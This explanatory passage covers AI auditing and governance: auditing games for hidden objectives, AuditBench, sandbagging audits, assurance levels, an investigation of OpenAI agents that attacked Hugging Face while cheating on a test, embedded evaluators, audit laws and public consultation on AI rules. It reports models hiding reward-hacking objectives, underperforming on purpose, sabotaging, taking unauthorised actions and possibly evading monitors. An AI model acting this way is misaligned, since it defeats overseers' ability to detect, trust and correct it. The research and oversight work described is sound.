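In Goyal's experiments the auditor knew what to look for. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used an "auditing game" to test the harder case, in which the auditor did not. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores the answers, and reward models have quirks. The researchers trained a language model to exploit such quirks and to conceal that it did so. In a later replica, the model's behaviours included recommending films for no reason and writing numbers with needless decimal places.

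Four teams then examined the original model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team with only API access did not.

The game involved one model and a single API-only team, so that team's skill or luck may have affected the result. The other teams received the weights and training data together, which makes it hard to say which mattered more. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) supports a role for the model's internals. Simple black-box methods failed on the replica once it had learned to hide its objective, but one internal feature was active when it exploited a quirk. No human team searched the replica, so nobody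 knows whether this feature would have been enough to reveal the objective.

AI systems can also act as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that uncovered a model's hidden goal without human help. Such agents can run far more trials than human teams could. The larger test in *AuditBench* is less favourable to white-box access. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret political loyalties or inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times per set of tools and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

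The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. The best tool, a black-box tool that used another AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models but lowered it by an average of 3.8 percentage points on the hardest group. No tool of either kind helped much on that group.

This does not show that internals contain less information. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, used its tools poorly. It ignored one of them in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available, and it often pursued the wrong fault because of misleading signals. A better auditor might learn more from the same access. The "black-box" tools also required more access than a chat window provides, such as the ability to write the opening words of the model's reply.

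False alarms are a further problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors could inspect the models' internals, yet they judged only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that did not underperform. Internal probes did better than black-box methods but also raised false alarms. Once the auditors could train the models, they judged two of the five correctly.

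Concealment probably explains much of the difficulty. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent at Anthropic identified all three models trained to sabotage the company, none of which had been trained to hide, and cleared two harmless ones.

### How much confidence an audit supports

A clean result from a three-week test is weaker evidence than one from a year of inspections, but a company can announce either as a "successful audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The level indicates how much confidence to place in the auditor's conclusion, which may be that the safeguards are poor.

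| Level | Typical access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several weeks of black-box tests on one system, with a few internal documents | The tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | The company ran the tests it described and followed its release rules in the cases examined | Faults outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
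| AAL-3, high | Several years of white-box access, with authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and records, with unannounced inspections | The company is complying even if it has every intention of cheating | Entirely new methods of evasion |

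At the higher levels, auditors also examine more of the company. An auditor may correctly find that the main public model is well controlled but miss a riskier version that staff use internally. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when people mistake a sound finding about one part for a finding about the whole.

They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable, and they expected AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest. The levels are a proposal, and no experiment has tested whether an AAL-2 audit catches more than an AAL-1 audit. Some of them work at organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have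 a professional interest in more auditing but also know the practical obstacles well.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Developers have real reasons to resist deep access. An auditor can use a model's word probabilities to work out parts of its design, which a rival would like to know. Details of the safety filters could help an attacker get past them. Training data and usage records may contain personal information. Auditors who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, even without meaning to.

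One technical answer is to let auditors work on a model without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor sends instructions through an API and the weights stay on the developer's servers. An auditor could also develop tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones, which would limit exposure of trade secrets and personal records. Companies can restrict each auditor to the files a task requires, log what the auditor opens and close the account automatically when the work ends.

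For the most sensitive material, auditors can work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person. Auditors could also work like the "clean team" in a company merger, which sees confidential records but takes no part in decisions where those records could create a conflict of interest. Non-disclosure agreements, liability for leaks and rules on conflicts of interest add legal protection. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

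The technical methods are less mature than the legal ones. An API that returns certain combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct the parameters it was meant to protect. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure enclaves, computing environments in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. These limits are a better argument for expanding access gradually than for refusing it.

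In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. Goyal's experiments concern model internals, not source code, but their results suggest that output testing is adequate for detecting a fairness gap and useless for detecting some manipulated answers.

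Developers may also resist deep access because a competent auditor could expose weak safeguards, which can lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. Enclaves and confidentiality agreements do not remove this motive.

The experiments on access all score auditors on whether they find the fault. The auditing game tested whether teams could identify the hidden objective, and nobody had to retrain the model afterwards. If the university proves that the city's system penalises foreign-sounding names, its audit has succeeded by the standard of these studies, but the benefits office can still renew the licence unless someone has the power to stop it.

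## Who sets the terms of an audit

An auditor usually works under an agreement with the organisation it examines. That agreement can limit an audit as much as a lack of skill or shallow access. Most of its terms fall under five questions.

1. **Who may enter?** The auditor may need the company's invitation, or may have a legal right to come in.
2. **Who sets the scope?** Somebody has to choose the systems, dates and questions that the audit covers.
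3. **Who may publish?** The auditor may be free to publish its report, or the company may be able to cut passages or keep the whole report private.
4. **Who pays?** An auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client.
5. **Who must act on the findings?** The company may have to correct a fault or explain why it hasn't, or it may be free to do nothing.

Suppose the invented city invites a university to test its benefits system. The city limits the test to last year's claims, keeps the right to cut confidential details from the report, and pays for the work. The university finds that claimants with foreign-sounding names get higher risk scores. The city has been fairly open, but it still doesn't have to correct the system. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the first two answers affect how likely the auditor is to be informed, the third affects who else is informed,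 and only the fifth concerns the right to decide.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a test. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in enough detail to answer all five questions.

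OpenAI invited the investigators for a two-day visit, then asked them back twice, so they spent six days on site between 29 July and 16 August.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how their reasoning developed, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

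OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and gave a reason for each. The investigators' own evidence supported the end date, but checking the reason for the start date was out of scope. The scope also excluded similar behaviour during training since May, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans to prevent a repeat. Readers of the report can therefore learn a lot about what the agents did but almost nothing about whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. The question of a wider pattern was an important omission, given how many similar episodes California later alleged.

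METR and Redwood could describe the general terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators state at the top of the public version that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. This is a useful safeguard because it lets readers know whether the auditor objected to deletions they can't judge themselves.

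METR took no fee but accepted free API credits. The investigators used them to run GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched more than a thousand very long transcripts. Some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. METR warns that its AI assistants made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and that more errors probably remain.

Nobody had to act on the findings. OpenAI wrote its own report, partly informed by the investigation, and METR did not see it before publication.

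METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. METR writes that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. The overseer had to anticipate the developer's reaction because the developer controlled whether there would be another investigation.

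METR nevertheless thought that the exercise set "an excellent precedent", and its account gives good grounds for that view. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected through its own search. When the investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI gave them a broader one, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators checked the full set and found that the agents in it had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators could not query the main model involved, but OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. METR revised its findings considerably after each return visit, so the extra access changed what the public learned.

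Some critics reject this kind of evaluation altogether. They argue that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill cannot stop it from doing anything. They also argue that evaluation leaves outsiders to show that a system is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. The August investigation is open to the first objection, since its terms gave METR no say over what OpenAI did next. The second applies less well, because Hugging Face had already shown that the system was dangerous. Without the investigators, the public would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's own account.

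### When the invitation does not come

A company that grants access voluntarily can also withhold it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the model to the UK AI Security Institute before the release. According to the FT, this was the first time the institute had not received a major model before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access.

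Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision, and its reasons are unknown. British officials reportedly feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist to align with the Trump administration, which had briefly restricted foreign access to two earlier Anthropic models in June. In August, the institute's testers had also caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory. Nothing in the reporting connects this to the missing test, but a voluntary arrangement would let a company avoid a critical tester without giving a reason.

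The British government did not criticise Anthropic. A spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic, and noted that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, called the decision a "worrying precedent". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth" and that governments should require independent testing.

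One missing test doesn't establish a policy, and a company could have a defensible reason for it. But the institute, one of the most capable public evaluators in the world, apparently had no legal means of insisting on the test. The EU's cybersecurity agency was in a similar position. After months of talks, it had begun testing the older Mythos 5 but still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that prominent organisations on the left and right had asked for its release. An evaluator may have good access under an unpublished framework, but outsiders cannot check what it allows the evaluator to examine or report.

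### Researchers without an invitation

Most academics and journalists test the publicly available product without negotiating access, and often the developer has not approved the testing. A student who submitted invented claims to the city's benefits system might find evidence of discrimination and still be accused of fraud. A researcher who tries to get dangerous answers out of a chatbot may look to the company much like a criminal who wants those answers.

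Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) proposes "safe harbors" for outside researchers. A safe harbor is a commitment not to punish researchers who follow certain rules, such as reporting flaws responsibly and not harming users. It can cover lawsuits, account suspensions or both. The brief reviews the policies and enforcement practices of seven major AI companies and finds that researchers lacked legal protection for work on AI safety. It also notes that companies restrict their models' functions in ways that can prevent researchers from finding faults.

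The value of a safe harbour depends partly on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the company decides, it can still suspend a critic and argue about the reasons afterwards. A company's promise also cannot bind a prosecutor, so full protection would need a change in the law or in prosecution policy.

Under a safe harbour, a researcher could enter without an invitation and publish without permission, which would settle two of the five questions in the researcher's favour. But a safe harbour would normally give only black-box access, so it could not replace an audit of a model's internals. It also would not require the company to fix the problems the researcher reports.

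### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies backed the more ambitious idea of embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they could watch models develop during training, follow release decisions, speak directly to staff, and report incidents. If METR's investigators had already been inside OpenAI in July, they would have had less need to wait for an invitation and might have seen the trouble begin.

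Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. Evaluators with access to a company's offices and systems still need the time, methods and freedom to reach conclusions that others can use.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They say AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. They also want each company to take in several evaluators and let them say publicly where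 they disagree with one another or with its staff.

The condition about other business is difficult for a firm like Accenture, which Anthropic chose as an embedded evaluator, to meet. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry it would examine. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and has itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. Several companies would contribute to a pooled fund and someone else could assign the evaluators, so no company could punish a harsh report by ending a contract.

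Changing who pays an evaluator would not remove all of its dependence on the company. METR took no fee for its August investigation, yet it still worried about losing future access. A fully independent evaluator would need both funding and a right of access that the company could not take away.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

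On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to send six people for four months, or roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three investigators in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The evaluators get what OpenAI thinks each assessment needs, such as selected models, training data and monitoring records. According to Mowshowitz, some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

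The November agreements divide control over scope. METR may set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Apollo will test four claims about "subversion", a model's covert work against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

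Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that the developer make safety claims and the evaluator try to confirm or refute them. If a claim is clear, neither side can easily change the standard after seeing the results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this approach. In her view, companies do not yet make claims precise enough to verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

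The two positions are partly compatible, because an evaluator can press a company to make its claims more precise. But a developer that writes the claims also sets much of the audit's scope. If OpenAI claimed only that its models had not attempted subversion on weekdays, a competent auditor could confirm the claim, but the public would learn very little from it.

### The dispute over publication

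Evaluators of frontier models have often needed a company's consent before publishing. Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded cases where evaluators could publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text, and others where the company wrote its own summary of the evaluator's findings. Writing the summary lets the company choose what to emphasize.

METR (2026) disclosed a stricter condition for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. In return, METR received a version of the model without the usual safeguards and could read its unedited reasoning. Requiring approval gives the company a veto over publication. Even if the company never uses it, the evaluator has to write with the company's reaction in mind.

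By September both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed freer publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication in private negotiations. The article relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. It describes bargaining positions that were changing quickly, so it is weak evidence about the terms the companies finally accepted.

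The companies said they were concerned that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The first measure could make staff reluctant to speak openly. The second would protect secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to compare companies, and experienced evaluators are scarce.

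Redaction is difficult because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Anthropic lists information about computing power and training among the things it cannot publish for commercial reasons. Yet Cotra points out that good results on a safety test are hard to interpret if training may have taught the model to game the test. To rule this out, an outsider needs to know about the training. If an evaluator sees the records but is not allowed to describe them, the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement. Cotra argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards on that basis, because they need to examine and dispute the evidence themselves.

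The terms Apollo has described for its work at OpenAI are a compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. It may not publish what employees have told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

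Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and no log survives, Apollo cannot publish the claim. It can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would know that evidence was missing, but not how serious it was. On paper, this arrangement is still clearly better than the approval METR needed in June. How well it works depends on how broadly OpenAI defines "confidential" and whether Apollo is willing to complain in public about a partner whose cooperation it needs.

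### What companies do with the findings

Publication matters less if the developer ignores what the evaluator reports. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how often developers respond. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

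The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings that might point to a safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a particular step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

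The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A developer may fix a fault quietly to avoid embarrassment or to keep attackers from learning about it. An evaluator may also have reported a fault privately, and the company may have fixed it before the report was published. But some of the 25 responses may concern faults that the developer already planned to fix, in which case the evaluation did not cause the fix. The study therefore measures how often outsiders can confirm a response, not how often evaluations change a system.

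If a company says nothing publicly about a finding, the next evaluator cannot tell whether to test a repair or report the same fault again. Governments rarely pressed companies to act. The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, with binding action in only one case. It compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting faults and checking the corrections.

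Apollo, which stands to gain work from embedded evaluation, also warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### Whether the newer rules require a correction

Lawmakers have begun to write audit rules with different purposes. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit from January 2028. California's SB 813, in its 2025 text, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers that volunteer, and would give certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would regulate auditors through a state register and rules of conduct.

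The table compares these three measures and the voluntary White House accord on entry, scope and the consequences of a bad finding.

| | Who may enter | Who sets the scope | What a bad finding can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The law, which makes compliance the subject of the audit | A penalty, if the Attorney General shows that the developer broke the law |
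| California SB 813 (2025 text) | An approved private body, if the developer seeks a certificate | The private body, under a plan that the state has approved | Loss of the certificate and the legal protection attached to it |
| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | Nobody gains a right of entry, but auditors must register | Whichever law requires the audit | Nothing under this bill, which deals with the auditor's conduct |
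| White House accord | An auditor that each company is to hire by 31 December 2026 | The company and the auditor, by contract | Discussion by a board committee, if the company convenes one |

The accord changes payment and publication least. A company that hires its own auditor will presumably pay it, and their contract will determine what the auditor may publish. OpenAI has presented its November agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, so the terms on redaction and employee interviews that Apollo accepted may be a fair guide to what other companies will offer.

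None of the four arrangements lets an auditor order a company to correct a fault. Illinois comes closest, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own safety plan, and an audit could supply the evidence. But the developer would have to correct only the faults that break a promise in its plan. If an auditor found a serious danger that the plan did not mention, the developer could leave it in place without breaking the law. The developer might also be able to weaken the plan, as companies can under SB 53.

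SB 813 would give developers a reason to satisfy the certifying body by offering them protection in court, but a developer that expected few lawsuits could give up the certificate and leave the fault uncorrected. AB 1405 could make auditors more trustworthy without requiring anyone to act on their findings. Under the accord, a company could hire an excellent auditor by 31 December, receive a highly critical report and change nothing without facing a legal penalty.

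Auditors cannot rely on the FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in Congress, unless it becomes law. Until some law requires companies to correct the faults that audits find, an auditor who discovers one must persuade the company to fix it or find a regulator, court or board that can order it to.

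## How AI companies consult the public

An auditor can check whether a model follows its developer's rules, but the developer normally writes those rules. In 2023, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledged that a small number of developers set the values of AI models and that the public had little say. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have since asked thousands of people how AI should behave. All three companies remained free to ignore the answers, so these exercises count as consultation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises concerned written rules, namely the constitution on which Anthropic trains Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave.

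### From a public vote to a trained model

Anthropic ran its experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which had been holding "Alignment Assemblies" to find out how collective input could shape AI. CIP saw Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, as a promising start because it steers a model through written principles. Developers often train a model by having people compare pairs of answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a language model makes many of these comparisons by consulting a list of principles, so changing the list changes the resulting model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the public can read and debate such a list much more easily than the unexplained choices of paid crowdworkers.

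For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools did not let the researchers balance it by race. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The filter would have excluded a claimant in the invented city who lost her rent money to a system she had never heard of.

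The website asked participants to ["Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"]

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a consultation run on Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

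The researchers then removed about three quarters of the statements, leaving 275. Most of their reasons were routine, such as duplication, nonsense or abuse. But they also removed requests that they thought a constitution could not fulfil. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything. That reason is weaker now that AI agents can send emails.

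### Counting the votes

A simple majority would have let a large group outvote a smaller one on every rule. Polis therefore sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and in this case it found two. The researchers ranked each statement by its "group-aware consensus" (GAC), the product of the agreement rates in the two groups:

**GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)**

Suppose group A contains two thirds of the participants and group B the rest. If 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement, about 77% of all participants support it, but its GAC is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, its GAC is 0.74.

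*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. GAC only partly addresses this. It protects a minority that votes differently on many statements, because the software will probably recognise it as a group, but it does little for a minority spread evenly across both groups. If 5% of each group used screen readers and all of them rejected a rule that everyone else accepted, the rule would still score 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90.

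Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too, which put the cut-off at a GAC of 0.723. They wanted lists of similar length so that the training would work and the comparison would be fair, but they acknowledged that no threshold was uniquely correct. Three people then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

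### What the public's rules changed

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps.

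| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a gap of 22 points means that people would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Training on the public's constitution therefore reduced the model's ability little, if at all, and the model showed less bias. It also answered some questions that the model trained on Anthropic's constitution avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

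With only one model of each kind, chance in training could account for some of the small differences. The tests also did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. The participants did not settle what the model should do when two of their principles conflict, so the model had to resolve those conflicts without their guidance.

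The public's model was an experiment, but Anthropic used one of its principles in Claude 3. The model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, lists a new principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. Anthropic's earlier constitution discouraged discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility, so the consultation probably caused this change. The change was small given that the consultation produced 95 ideas, even though Anthropic's rules already covered about half of them.

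### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI chose the winners and said from the start that the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a talk that CIP's founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, gave for the company's forum. Both also worked on Anthropic's experiment.

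OpenAI later moved from funding other people's consultation methods to running its own. When it released a new Model Spec in February 2025, it reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications", but said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, describes a larger effort. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. The process had five steps.

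1. OpenAI prepared questions on which people might reasonably disagree, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. AI models wrote four answers to each.
2. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 questions and explained the rankings.
3. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Model Spec and ranked the same answers as it thought the Spec required.
4. Where the two rankings differed, either a researcher or another AI model proposed a change to the Spec.
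5. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt.

Participants, who had not read the Spec, agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI took this as broad public agreement with the Spec, but participants had agreed only with the model's interpretation of it. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced that interpretation, so some of the agreement may reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than what the Spec required.

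The human researcher sometimes noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read hundreds of thousands of rankings. OpenAI also worried that the public might not see a largely automated process as legitimate.

### Which proposals OpenAI accepted

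The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise what OpenAI did with three of the resulting proposals.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
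| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Need for more research and better safeguards |

OpenAI distinguished clarifications, which fit the Spec's existing principles, from changes of principle. The adopted proposal in the table is a clarification. The rejected one would have loosened a restriction that OpenAI wanted to keep. OpenAI had already said it intended to eventually allow the content covered by the erotica proposal, so public support could at most have affected the timing. OpenAI also warned that it would be less likely to accept changes to the higher-ranking rules. Its reviewers also considered product changes already under way, so the company might have made some of the adopted changes without the survey.

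OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling the participants. They had judged answers one at a time, so they had no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to each of a million voters. But OpenAI had designed the survey, and it could have explained the risk and asked again. It also acknowledged that it never showed participants its final proposals. OpenAI may have been right to refuse a popular but dangerous request, but its refusal shows that the participants had no control over the outcome.

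A follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked at the reasons behind the rankings. It published about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for answers to 986 questions. Many of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted an answer without moral or religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or discuss the harm to women.

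Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. In the full dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people gave one of OpenAI's ready-made criteria an average rating of 6, its weight would be 6 × 2 = 12. A criterion written by a participant would have a weight of 6 with the same rating, because only its writer saw and rated it. The method therefore favoured OpenAI's criteria. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, participants voted on one another's statements.

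Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria for each question, and they acknowledged that it often reflects the dominant views. In a test with 982 people, both versions correctly predicted a little over 60% of the time which of two new answers a person would prefer, compared with 50% by chance. Both are useful summaries of a group's views, but a rule that followed either one would still disappoint many individuals.

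### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's Community Forums give participants more time to think. Meta runs them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how discussion changed their views.

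An early Meta forum in 2022 brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. Majorities accepted that a chatbot could behave like a human, or use past conversations to improve its answers, if it told users. The results were advisory, unlike the binding rulings on individual posts by Meta's separate Oversight Board.

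Discussion addresses one weakness of OpenAI's survey by letting participants hear about risks and trade-offs before they answer. It also gives the people who write the briefing material more influence over the result. The table below shows who made the main decisions in each exercise.

| Decision | Anthropic and CIP, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | The researchers | OpenAI | Meta and its partners |
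| Who took part | The researchers, through a survey company | OpenAI | Meta and its partners |
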